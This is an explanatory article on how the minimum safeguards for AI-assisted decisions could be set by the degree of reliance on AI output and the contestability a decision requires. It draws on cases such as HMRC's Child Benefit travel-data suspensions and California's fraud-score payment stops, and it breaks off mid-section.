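# Proportionate safeguards for AI-assisted decisions: how reliance and contestability set the minimum

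## What it means to rely on AI in a decision and to contest the result

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person or an organisation in which the output of an AI system plays some part, from providing background information to determining the outcome. Public bodies and companies make such decisions about benefits, visas, loans and jobs. They may owe the people concerned certain protections, such as notice of the decision or a way to get a wrong result changed. Minimum safeguards are the protections an organisation must have in place before it may use AI for a given kind of decision. People disagree about what should set that minimum. One proposal is to consider how far the decision depends on the AI output together with how open to challenge the decision has to be.

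### A data match that stopped payments

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit, which normally goes only to people who live in the UK. In August 2025 HMRC began checking for claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' details with passenger data from travel companies and gave HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. HMRC opened enquiries, immediately suspended the payments and wrote to the claimants to ask for evidence that they lived in the UK. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries.

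Many of the claimants still lived in the UK. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure, and someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned over the land border could look like an emigrant. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) found that HMRC knew the data could not establish residence on their own. In a September letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), said that about 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases involved eligible claimants. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

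The claimant is the decision subject, the person or organisation the decision is about. HMRC is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide. The provider is the organisation that built the system, and the closest fit here is the Home Office, which ran the match. The match compared two sets of records without machine learning, so some people might not call it AI. That makes little difference to the claimant, since a fraud score from a trained model could have stopped the money in the same way.

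In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, to score nearly 10 million pandemic unemployment claims for signs of fraud. Based on those scores, the department stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning anyone. *The 2022-23 Budget*, from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reports that about 600,000 of them proved legitimate. Pondera was the provider, but the choice to warn people first belonged to the department, as deployer, and they would have gone unwarned even if the scores had been more accurate.

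### How far the outcome depends on the output

Reliance is the degree to which the outcome depends on the AI output, and it has three levels. At the lowest level, the output informs an official, who considers it alongside other evidence, as an asylum caseworker might do with the result of a language-recognition tool. At the middle level, the system recommends a result or ranks the cases, and nothing happens until a person acts. At the highest level, the output determines the result unless someone intervenes. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes this level of reliance at Norway's immigration directorate, where the system itself approves some family residence and citizenship applications and a caseworker assesses the rest.

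The top step, from recommending to determining, is a bigger change than it looks. On an older scale of automation, the computer acts at one level only if a human approves, and at the next level it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, because an action can't happen without approval, whereas a veto only stops an action that would otherwise go ahead. A practical test is to ask what happens to a benefit claim if the official does nothing. The system was only recommending if the claim stays as it was, and it was determining if the payment stops anyway.

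Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, even a routine one, but they add that the human also needs the capacity, information and authority to make the position effective. Reliance in practice (actual reliance) may therefore be higher than the written procedure states (nominal reliance).

Actual reliance rose at HMRC because of a staffing problem. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of a UK job in payroll tax records before HMRC contacted anyone, and this check removed 12% of the matches. The experienced staff HMRC wanted for the rollout were not available in time, and HMRC judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. A workshop in May 2025 therefore moved the check to the end of the process. The remaining early checks covered whether the claimant had died, no longer received the benefit or was already under another enquiry, but not where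 the claimant lived. Whoever opened the enquiry had little reason to depart from the match, so reliance in the decision to suspend had in effect reached the top step. The cross-government board had approved the rollout after reviewing the pilot, which included the payroll check, and HMRC had no duty to tell the board about the change.

The harm the change did is hard to isolate. The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed ineligibility in 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. But the rollout also used travel data going back five years, compared with 12 months in the pilot, and HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

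Actual reliance can also exceed nominal reliance when the procedure has not changed. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is that the people overseeing the system have weak authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic, including that operators can always override a system. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, highlights the supervisor's example from Poland, where an algorithm sorted jobseekers into categories from 2014 to 2019. Employment advisers had less power over the result in practice than they had formally.

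Deployers may not know how much their decisions rely on AI. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. In a finding quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, it concluded that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement and did not realise it. The sample is small and the ICO's wording is cautious, but a deployer's own description of its process is weak evidence of how much it actually relies on AI.

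### Why sorting cases counts as deciding

Anyone placing a case on this scale must first identify the right decision. HMRC first decided to suspend the payments, and later decided whether to continue or end the benefit. It received claimants' evidence only after the suspension. In *What is ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, the ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a human took part at the right point.

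The mistake is easiest to make with triage, the sorting of cases into queues or risk groups. Between 2015 and 2020, the Home Office used a tool that gave visa applicants one of three risk levels, based partly on nationality, and officials scrutinised those rated higher risk more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a court heard the case. Palmiotto notes that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer.

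A sorting tool affects outcomes in two ways. It determines how closely an official examines a case, and closer examination turns up more objections. It also determines which cases a person sees at all, so nobody can notice the ones it wrongly passed over. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, add that a multi-stage process can automate decisions for some groups of people even where human involvement seems adequate overall.

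Triage should be treated as a decision and placed on the scale like any other, because the harm from a sorting error varies. After Brexit, the UK used automated sorting to send residence applications to caseworkers with suitable experience. The European Commission has argued that errors in this sort of tool matter little because officials can redirect a misplaced case by hand. Palmiotto counters that in a hospital emergency room, a green code instead of a red one can put a patient in serious danger. The ICO, also using a hospital example, treats triage based on a predicted risk level as an automated decision in its own right if no human is meaningfully involved. On this scale, sending a file to a senior caseworker would need few safeguards, and choosing whom to investigate would need considerably more.

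A deployer's statement about its use of AI can leave the role of AI in a decision unclear. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation. The Department for Work and Pensions answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This leaves open whether a model ranks or selects the claims that an official then refers.

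### What it takes to contest a decision

Contestability is the ability of a person subject to a decision to learn of it, challenge it on stated grounds and have it changed if it is wrong. The term has no settled meaning beyond that. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no consensus on the nature of contestability, only agreement that it serves to protect individuals. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes the steps of an ideal challenge. The person learns of the decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is warranted and argues for a change. The other side may then justify the output, and someone rules on the dispute.

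Contesting a decision therefore takes more than an explanation. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high for their income, and the justification is that lending above the bank's debt-to-income threshold would break its responsible-lending policy. The applicant can challenge the facts, if the bank has the wrong figure for the debts, or the norm, if a fair-lending principle ought to override the policy. Either challenge can succeed only if the applicant can reach someone with the power to change the result.

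Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better result next time, such as paying off some debt before reapplying. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by whether the person thinks the decision was correct (recourse) or incorrect (contestation). A Child Benefit claimant who had lived in Belfast throughout had nothing to change, so recourse would not have helped.

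Human oversight before a decision can prevent errors, but it gives the decision subject no say. Claimants cleared by HMRC's payroll check, for example, never had to prove anything and did not even know about the match. A complaint about service lets people object to how they were treated, but not to the decision itself. To challenge a decision about their eligibility, HMRC's claimants could ask for a formal reconsideration or appeal. Separately, they could seek compensation for financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. But a claimant whose payments were restored may never complain, even though the suspension was a mistake.

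Counts of mistakes depend on who manages to respond. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and California permanently closed the accounts of claimants who did not verify their identity. Some of these people had no doubt moved abroad or made false claims. Others, as the Legislative Analyst's Office points out, may have given up after trying to send documents, or may have already used up their benefits and seen no reason to log in. The counts of 14,400 and 600,000 are therefore best read as minimums.

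### Contestability that exists and contestability that is necessary

Available contestability is how open a decision currently is to challenge, and required contestability is how open it should be, given what is at stake. In HMRC's first rollout, claimants had a right of appeal but no chance to respond before their payments stopped, and those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. In the second rollout, from March 2026, HMRC simplified the forms and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. These changes increased available contestability, but required contestability stayed the same because a family stood to lose the same income as before.

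Confusing the contestability a system provides with the contestability a decision requires reverses the meaning of a grade. Suppose an analyst grades California's suspensions as "low contestability", meaning that claimants had no notice and limited means of reversing a suspension. A colleague who takes the grade for required contestability will conclude that little was at stake and that light safeguards will do, when the missing notice was a reason for stronger ones. Published scales make this error easy to make. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Scale with more than twenty quantitative criteria. A high score on it means that a system already provides strong contestability, whereas a high grade for required contestability means that the deployer still has to provide it. Any scheme that combines reliance with contestability to set safeguards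 has to use the required kind.

### Matching protection to need

Every protection takes somebody's time. Early in the pandemic, California's department could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand, but from May to July 2020 it sent an average of 24,000 a day for manual processing. The backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims. Requiring a person to examine every case can therefore hurt the people waiting for a decision. At HMRC, skilled staff were scarce. Money was probably not the constraint, since HMRC expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent and the government usually expects at least £3.

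Most regulators favour proportionality, meaning that protection should match the need for it but never fall below a minimum. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. In all cases, it wants the deployer to define and document the oversight and to support it with training and technical safeguards. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the oversight such a system needs depends on how risky and autonomous it is and where the deployer uses it.

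There are four main ways to set the minimum safeguards. Grading by reliance and required contestability together raises the minimum as the outcome depends more on the AI output and as the decision subject has more need of a way to challenge it. A single legal line attaches special safeguards to solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. Grading by impact sets protections for each system or decision according to how serious its possible effects are. Under proof before use, a deployer may not rely on a system until the deployer has evidence that the reliance is justified.

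## Setting safeguards by reliance and contestability together

A deployer rates each decision from 1 to 3 for reliance and for required contestability before using AI to make it. Reliance is 1 if the AI output informs the decision, 2 if it recommends a decision and 3 if it determines the decision.

No published scheme appears to use exactly these two scales. The version below combines parts of several related proposals, and its table is an illustration that no regulator applies. The closest text is the *Contestability* guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency. Under it, a government agency should notify people, and tell them how to seek a review, when an AI system materially influenced an action with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A system that only recommended a decision to an official counts as having influenced it. Notice therefore depends on both the AI's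 role and the effect on the person, but each is a yes-or-no test, so a recommendation and a fully automatic refusal call for the same notice.

### Why one score is not enough

Two decisions can have the same stakes but rely on AI to very different degrees. Suppose two offices pay the same benefit. In one, an official looks at travel data alongside payroll and school records before deciding whether to stop a payment. In the other, a match in the travel data stops the payment automatically. A family would lose the same income in both cases, so safeguards based only on stakes would be the same for both offices. But the second office has nobody to notice that a parent still draws a salary from a local employer, and a flaw in its data will affect every family with a similar travel record.

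HMRC went from something like the first arrangement to something like the second when it moved its payroll check to the end of the process. The stakes for Child Benefit claimants did not change, so a deployer that reviews its safeguards only when the stakes change would not have reviewed them.

Reliance alone is also a poor guide to setting safeguards. An online shop that chooses which coats to show a customer without human involvement relies on its system as much as an agency that stops benefits automatically. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, Krafft and Zweig (2019) argue that holding such a shop to the standards of health care or flight safety would be unnecessary and would tie up resources in government and business.

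A single score also doesn't show which protection is missing. In 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed placing each system on a single scale according to how severe and how likely a possible harm is. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) describes how Ferdinand Müller, Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner replace this scale with a matrix. One axis covers risks from the system itself, such as biased training data or results that nobody can interpret. The other covers risks from how people use it.

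Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates for US judges whether a defendant will reoffend. It does badly on both axes, because a defendant's freedom is at stake and because researchers found in 2016 that it overestimated the risk for people of colour. COMPAS uses 137 parameters, and another group of researchers reduced the distortion by using fewer. That change could in theory move the program from the red zone of the matrix to the yellow. It would improve the program's position only on the system axis, because the defendant's freedom would still be at stake.

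A benefit office could use separate levels for reliance and contestability in the same way. If it knows only that its automatic stops are "high risk", it can't tell whether to bring back a human check or warn claimants first. With separate levels, it can see that a human check would lower its reliance on the system, but that no change to the system would lower the contestability the decision requires.

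Required contestability should have its own scale because it depends on what the decision does to the person, which a deployer has to take as given. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, places AI deployments on three dimensions: who decides, how much humans are involved in the process, and who answers for the outcome. Engin treats contestability, like transparency and fairness, as a condition that affects where a deployment should sit on those dimensions, and argues that making it a further dimension would inflate the framework. That is a fair point about available contestability, which a deployer can change by opening an appeals desk.

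Engin also acknowledges that the three dimensions often vary together in practice. If reliance and required contestability did too, one scale might be enough for both. The shop and the two benefit offices show that the two can vary separately, but a few examples can't show how often this happens.

### What raises required contestability

Severity is how much a wrong decision harms the person. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, a 2022 article by Krafft, Zweig and König that revises the consumer report's scheme, also counts how many people a system affects, because small harms add up. Its example is a search engine that favours its own products in the adverts it shows. An appeal is a poor remedy for that, since no single user is harmed enough to bother appealing and none can see what unbiased adverts would have looked like. Large numbers of affected people are therefore a reason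 for outside monitoring more than for individual challenge.

Irreversibility matters because a successful challenge is worth less if nobody can undo the decision. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. In their public administration examples, a caseworker can easily amend a pending note on a file but may need a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse a completed filing. For the decision subject, the test has to be wider, because reversing a decision may not undo the harm it caused. An official can restart a suspended payment in seconds, but the family may already have missed the rent.

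A decision also needs to be more open to challenge if people can reasonably dispute the facts or values behind it. With HMRC's travel data, the facts were open to dispute. Values are in dispute when a court uses a reoffending score, because someone has to decide how much worse it is to detain a person who would not have reoffended than to release one who reoffends. Krafft and colleagues point out that regulators cannot easily settle such trade-offs and may need to involve the people with a stake in them.

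Legal entitlement may oblige the deployer to make a decision contestable. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, note that the US constitution often requires contestability in government decisions about individuals, as an element of due process, and that state or federal law may prescribe procedures for a particular programme. The relevant entitlement for placing a decision on the scale is an entitlement to the outcome. A job applicant, for example, has no right to the job. An applicant can expect a system not to discriminate by gender or ethnicity, but this expectation doesn't help to tell decisions apart because almost everyone else can expect the same.

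The remaining feature is the lack of an alternative. A shopper who gets poor recommendations can get a second opinion from another shop, but a taxpayer can't take a return to a different tax authority. Krafft and Zweig add that competing providers should use different systems. If every lender used the same credit model, an applicant it wrongly rejected could be turned down by all of them.

There is no agreed way to turn these five features into a level. For illustration, suppose severity and irreversibility set a starting level of 1, 2 or 3. The level then rises by one, to a maximum of 3, if at least two of the other three features apply. A refused parking permit would start at 1 and rise to 2, because residents who meet the council's criteria have a right to a permit and nobody else issues them. The threshold of two is arbitrary. With a threshold of one, almost every public decision would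 rise by a level, since public bodies rarely have competitors.

### A table of minimum safeguards

The table shows what each combination of reliance and contestability might require. Each cell lists only the safeguards it adds. A decision also needs the safeguards in every cell that is above its own, to the left of it, or both.

| Reliance | Required contestability 1 | Required contestability 2 | Required contestability 3 |
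|---|---|---|---|
| **1: the output informs** | A named person responsible for the use; a record of the output's part in the decision; correction of wrong data | Notice of the AI's part; reasons for the result; reconsideration by a person on request | Access to the evidence; appeal to someone independent of the original decision |
| **2: the output recommends** | Regular checks on a sample of outputs | Reconsideration that draws on evidence other than the output | Warning before an adverse result takes effect, with time to respond |
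| **3: the output determines** | Constant monitoring, and a person able to stop the system | A search for similar errors whenever a challenge succeeds | No adverse effect until a person has considered any response |

A decision at level 2 on both scales therefore needs the safeguards in four cells, and a decision at level 3 on both needs all nine. Moving right mostly adds ways for the person to find out about a decision and get it changed. Moving down adds protection against errors that no official would notice. The search for similar errors is in the bottom row because a system that determines results will repeat a mistake wherever the same data occur. Landau and colleagues also value challenges as a way to discover systemic errors.

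The bottom-right cell is consistent with its row because the output still determines the result for everyone who doesn't respond, even though a person has to consider the cases of those who do. At HMRC, the people who didn't respond lost their benefit.

Throughout the table, moving up either scale never removes a safeguard. If S(r, c) is the set of safeguards for reliance r and required contestability c, then S(r, c) is contained in S(r′, c′) whenever r′ ≥ r and c′ ≥ c. For example, a deployer that automates a decision cannot drop written reasons by arguing that software treats everyone alike. Krafft and Zweig apply the same rule to their five regulatory classes, numbered 0 to 4. A class 3 system, whose workings an expert panel must be able to trace, must also meet the requirements of classes 0 to 2.

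A deployer that moves down a scale may need fewer safeguards. For example, one that restores a real human check goes from reliance 3 to 2 and no longer has to hold results back. This gives deployers a reason to restore human judgement, but also a reason to claim a check that exists only on paper. The level has to reflect actual reliance, which is hard to measure.

The table covers only the safeguards that the use of AI adds, and people keep their existing rights. The Australian guidance likewise supplements existing administrative law. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that even strong evidence that a system works cannot waive independent legal constraints.

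### Three decisions in the table

Suppose an AI tool summarises a weekly project meeting, and the team leader glances at the summary before assigning tasks. The summary informs the decision, and a mistake would do little harm because anyone who attended can point it out. Reliance and required contestability are both at level 1, so a named owner, a record and a way to correct the summary are enough. The same tool would need far more safeguards if it summarised a claimant's disability assessment for an official who was not there. Required contestability would be 3, and reliance would also rise if the official had no other information.

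A tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter has reliance 2. Losing a chance at a job is a significant harm, so required contestability starts at 2. What makes a good candidate is open to dispute, but applicants have no right to the post and can usually apply elsewhere. Only one of the three extra features applies, so the level stays at 2. Krafft and colleagues also put applicant selection in the middle of their five classes.

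The reliance and contestability levels for a shortlist can both rise. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the other 470 are rejected unread. The ranking alone decides those applications, so reliance is 3. If most employers in the sector use the same tool, required contestability also rises to 3, because applicants can no longer get a fresh assessment by applying elsewhere. A shortlist that looks like a moderate case may then need every safeguard in the table for most applicants.

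An automatic stop of benefits is at level 3 for both reliance and contestability. The payment stops unless someone intervenes, and the loss is severe for a family that depends on the money. The other features also support these levels, since the facts may be wrong, no other office pays the benefit, and the claimant is legally entitled to it. The pilot version of the Digital Transformation Agency guidance lists benefits granted by legislation as a legal effect.

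HMRC's first rollout lacked two safeguards that this standard requires, a warning and a hold on suspensions until someone had read the claimant's reply. The second rollout added at least the warning. The warning would have been needed even with the pilot's payroll check, which lowered reliance to 2 at best. The table still requires a warning at that level because the family had just as much to lose.

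People will place the same decision differently depending on their standpoint. Krafft and Zweig accept this and propose a workshop in which all the important parties discuss a system until they largely agree. The result will depend on who is invited. Employers and software vendors, for example, might quickly settle on 2 and 2 for a shortlist if no rejected applicant takes part.

### What earlier two-scale schemes measure

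Regulators and researchers have paired scales like these for more than a decade. Their schemes contain most of the parts of the table above, but none has separate axes for reliance and required contestability.

The oldest is a grid for medical software from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, IMDRF (2014). One axis is how significant the software's information is to the healthcare decision. The software may inform clinical management without triggering near-term action, drive it by guiding the next test or treatment, or treat or diagnose directly. The other axis is the patient's condition, which can be non-serious, serious or critical. Each combination falls into a category from I to IV, with IV the highest. Software that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV. The forum still builds on the grid in its guidance on software risks, IMDRF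 (2025).

The information axis comes close to measuring reliance, but it records only nominal reliance. IMDRF lists the user's dependence on the output and ability to detect errors in it among the factors that affect patient safety, but it bases the category on the manufacturer's statement of intended use. Software meant to inform doctors stays at the lowest level of significance even if they follow it every time. The other axis captures some reliance, because a condition can count as critical partly for its urgency, which leaves the user less chance to reflect on the output. Neither axis covers whether the patient could question the result.

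The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a different pair of factors in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI models whose output supports regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The first is model influence, which the law firm Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) defines as the contribution of the output relative to other sources of information. The second is decision consequence, which the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) describes as the significance of an adverse outcome from an incorrect decision. Together they make up the model's risk, which determines how thoroughly a company must show that the model is credible.

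Model influence is the better definition of reliance because it compares the output with the other evidence the decision-maker has. The same output has less influence alongside a large clinical trial than alone. Decision consequence covers severity but leaves out the other features that raise required contestability. Those features matter little here, since the decisions are about drugs and the patients who will take the drugs have no part in the process.

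The horizontal axis of Krafft and Zweig's original matrix is the harm that wrong judgements could do to individuals and to society as a whole. The vertical axis is the possibility of re-evaluation, which a person may get by objecting, seeking a second opinion or switching provider. Risk rises as these options disappear, so the vertical axis measures available contestability. Adding an appeal to a decision to stop someone's benefits moves that decision towards the safe end of the matrix, but doesn't change its position on a scale of required contestability.

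Krafft and Zweig did not include an axis for reliance. In the revised version with König, they replaced the re-evaluation axis with the scope for "agency loss", the gap between what a system does and what the people it affects can legitimately expect of it. The scope is larger if people have few alternatives, if they cannot judge the outputs for themselves, if the system is complex enough to behave unpredictably or if the process is fully automated. This axis therefore combines reliance with the lack of alternatives, so it has the same problem as a single score. A public office where officials make every decision and an automated lender with many rivals could have equal scope for agency loss, but the office's clients need a way to challenge the officials, while the lender's customers need a person to look at their application.

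The newest scheme recommends how much to rely on AI instead of taking reliance as an input. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its AI Decision Matrix rates decisions by ambiguity, or how clearly data determine the answer, and by risk, which combines the consequences of a wrong decision with how hard they are to reverse. It recommends that companies automate decisions that are low on both and keep humans in the lead on those that are high on both. If only ambiguity is high, staff can experiment with AI and revise its mistakes. If only risk is high, the company should set guardrails and have people manage the exceptions. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, lets AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in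 its app, on the condition that they never get a price wrong.

This advice for managers describes high risk in financial, operational and reputational terms, and neither axis covers the customer's ability to challenge a decision. It could easily mislead a benefits agency. A rule that ends payments after a fixed period abroad looks unambiguous, so a manager might classify stopping payments as high risk and low ambiguity and automate it within guardrails. At HMRC, the doubt was whether the claimant had gone abroad at all, and a clear rule did not remove that doubt.

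### Turning two levels into one

The safeguards table needs no overall score. A decision at (3,1), with reliance 3 and required contestability 1, needs a different list of safeguards from a decision at (2,2), and neither list contains the other. But an organisation with 200 systems and one audit team has to rank the systems, and a regulator may want a single threshold above which deployers must seek approval. The three obvious ways to combine the levels give three different rankings of these two decisions.

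| Way of combining | Score of (3,1) | Score of (2,2) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two levels | 3 | 2 | (3,1) |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Product | 3 | 4 | (2,2) |

Suppose software that allocates office desks with nobody checking is rated (3,1), and the job shortlist is rated (2,2). If auditors ranked decisions by the higher of the two levels, they would check the desks first, which seems wrong, whereas ranking by the product would put the shortlist first. The product also agrees with the safeguards table in one respect, because r × c is the number of cells in that table that apply to a decision, three for the desks and four for the shortlist.

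The sum and the product depend on the size of the gaps between levels, but the numbers only show the levels' order. If the labels were 1, 2 and 4, to reflect the bigger jump from recommending to determining, the sum would put the desks ahead by 5 to 4 and the product would tie at 4. Taking the higher level gives the same ranking under either set of labels. It also prevents a low level on one scale from cancelling a high level on the other. Its drawback is that five of the nine cells share the top score of 3.

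Earlier grids are consistent with adding the two levels. In the IMDRF grid, software that diagnoses a non-serious condition is in category II, and so is software that drives care in a serious one. Adding the levels reproduces the whole grid if totals of 2 and 3 share category I. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) combines model influence with decision consequence into five grades from low to high, which match the five possible totals. Neither scheme presents its grades as sums.

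All three methods also treat the scales as interchangeable. An asylum caseworker who weighs a language-recognition result alongside other evidence is at (1,3), and every method gives this case the same score as the desks. An audit team could rank by required contestability first and use reliance only to break ties. That would put the asylum case ahead of the desks, but also ahead of a fully automated job rejection at (3,2), which is harder to defend. Safin and Balta avoid formulas in their own two-scale scheme for AI agents. They sketch curves through equally workable combinations and leave the deployer to judge where a system falls. This makes the imprecision clearer, but gives an auditor little to check.

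Kandikatla and Radeljić's loan example shows a problem for any scheme that includes reliance. They grade automated loan approval high on both influence and consequence, so they prescribe their strongest oversight, in which a loan officer makes the final decision. But if the officer really does decide, the model's influence is no longer high. That lowers the grade, and the bank could then argue that it no longer needs the officer. The lower grade should therefore apply only while the check that justifies it stays in place. HMRC's rollout, by contrast, kept its approval after the payroll check had moved.

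### Whether an easy appeal permits more reliance

People who accept both scales can still disagree about how the two interact. On one view, a deployer may rely more heavily on AI if the decision is easy to appeal, because appeals will correct the mistakes. On the other, heavy reliance calls for a stronger appeal process, and having one doesn't reduce the other safeguards the deployer must provide.

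Krafft and Zweig's report supports requiring fewer safeguards when people can contest a decision. They regard a monopoly as risky but argue that a right to contest the result can reduce that risk, and on their matrix lower risk means fewer demands for transparency. In some German states, for example, software already checks annual income-tax returns, and a taxpayer who objects can have a human official reassess the case at any time. Relying on objections may also be a better use of officials' time than checking every return, because it directs them to the cases where someone thinks something is wrong.

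The EDPS takes a stricter line on the related question of human oversight. According to its 2026 checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes is deficient in design, and a deployer should mitigate the risks before putting it into use. The EDPS does not discuss appeals here, but the same reasoning applies to them, since a system that generates thousands of successful appeals has the same defect and relies on the people it harmed to get its errors corrected. In its 2025 report, the EDPS also warned that overreliance can grow when people assume human operators will catch every anomaly. Officials could become careless in the same way if they assume that anyone who receives a wrong decision will appeal.

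Heavy reliance also removes other chances to catch a mistake. Safin and Balta observe that the more a system acts by itself, the less people can correct it. An appeal may be the only check left when the output determines the result rather than just informing an official. Krafft and colleagues seem to have moved toward this view. Their revised matrix no longer lists a right to object among the factors that lower risk, and it counts full automation as raising risk because it removes human re-evaluation as a final safeguard.

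If a deployer removes an official's check on a system's decisions, appeals have to correct a larger share of the errors to make up for it. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 wrong. The check catches half of the errors, and 20% of the people who still receive a wrong decision appeal successfully, which leaves 2,000 errors. Without the check, all 5,000 errors reach people, and 3,000 of those people must win an appeal to keep the total at 2,000. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct therefore has to triple, from 20% to 60%.

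More generally, if the check catches a share k of the errors and appeals correct a share a of the rest, appeals alone would have to correct a share k + a − ka to correct as many errors overall. The offsetting view looks better when the check is poor. A check that catches only 10% of errors could be removed if appeals corrected 28% of them instead of 20%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time people spend living with a wrong decision before they win an appeal.

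Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the contestability that is available with the contestability that a decision requires. An existing appeal reduces the harm from errors, as Krafft and Zweig argue, and helps to meet the requirement. But it changes neither the requirement nor the reliance, so the decision stays in the same cell. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* similarly separates reliance and contestability, with one duty to limit reliance to what the evidence warrants and another to provide effective challenge and correction. UK data protection law also attaches safeguards to heavy reliance. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), covers those that a deployer must put in place for solely automated decisions with significant effects.

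A narrower version of the offsetting view still holds. An easy appeal can reasonably replace a routine check before the decision if people can see an error and correct it before it does them much harm. A German taxpayer receives an assessment and knows their own income, so an objection may work well enough. A job applicant far down a ranking sees only a rejection and has nothing to compare it with. HMRC's claimants could see the mistake, but many found out because their payments had already stopped.

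## The layers of safeguards and how designers build them

A case can pass through eight layers of safeguards. The deployer classifies the use before any case arises. For each case, it tells the person that AI was involved, keeps a record and gives reasons. Someone reviews the decision before it takes effect, and a different person hears any appeal. If the decision was wrong, the deployer corrects it and makes up for the harm. Monitoring and outside audits check for faults across many cases. The table of minimum safeguards sets how much of each layer a decision needs, but the layers also depend on each other.

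Suppose a benefit agency automatically stops child benefit when travel data suggest that a claimant has been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Marie, an invented claimant, lives with her two children in Newry, near the Irish border. In June she flew from Belfast to Málaga for a week, flew back to Dublin and took the bus home. The agency's data contain only the outbound flight, so the system marks her payments to stop. Reliance and required contestability are both at level 3.

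### Classifying the use

A classification should name the decision, its two levels, the official responsible and the checks that justify those levels. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) also recommend that the deployer record why it wanted the system, which process the system replaced, what suppliers agreed to and what any impact assessment found. Their approach, reviewability, comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the result was right.

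A mistake at this stage weakens every later layer. If Marie's agency treated the match as only an aid for officials, it would rate reliance at 1, and she would get no warning before her payments stopped.

A meeting summary needs only a line in a register, but designers of an automatic stop should test the later layers before launch. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a report on a workshop about AI in US government programmes, recommends testing the means of challenge on real-world examples and involving the people the system will affect. A test with families in Newry would probably have found someone who flies out of Belfast and comes home through Dublin. The report also recommends that contracts require contestability from suppliers and bar them from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. Without such terms, an agency may be unable to show an appeal body how the match works.

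### Notice that AI was involved

The person needs to know what the deployer has decided or intends to decide, what part the AI played, when the result takes effect and how to respond. A useful letter to Marie would explain that an automatic check had found her flight to Spain on 7 June but no return flight, rather than refer vaguely to "a change in your circumstances". It would also state that her payments would stop on 1 November and list evidence she could send, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter.

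A person who gets no notice can't send evidence to a reviewer and is unlikely to appeal in time. Notice has to come earlier when a decision must be easier to contest. It also needs more detail about the data when the decision relies more heavily on AI, because there may be no official who can explain the case over the phone.

### A record of what happened

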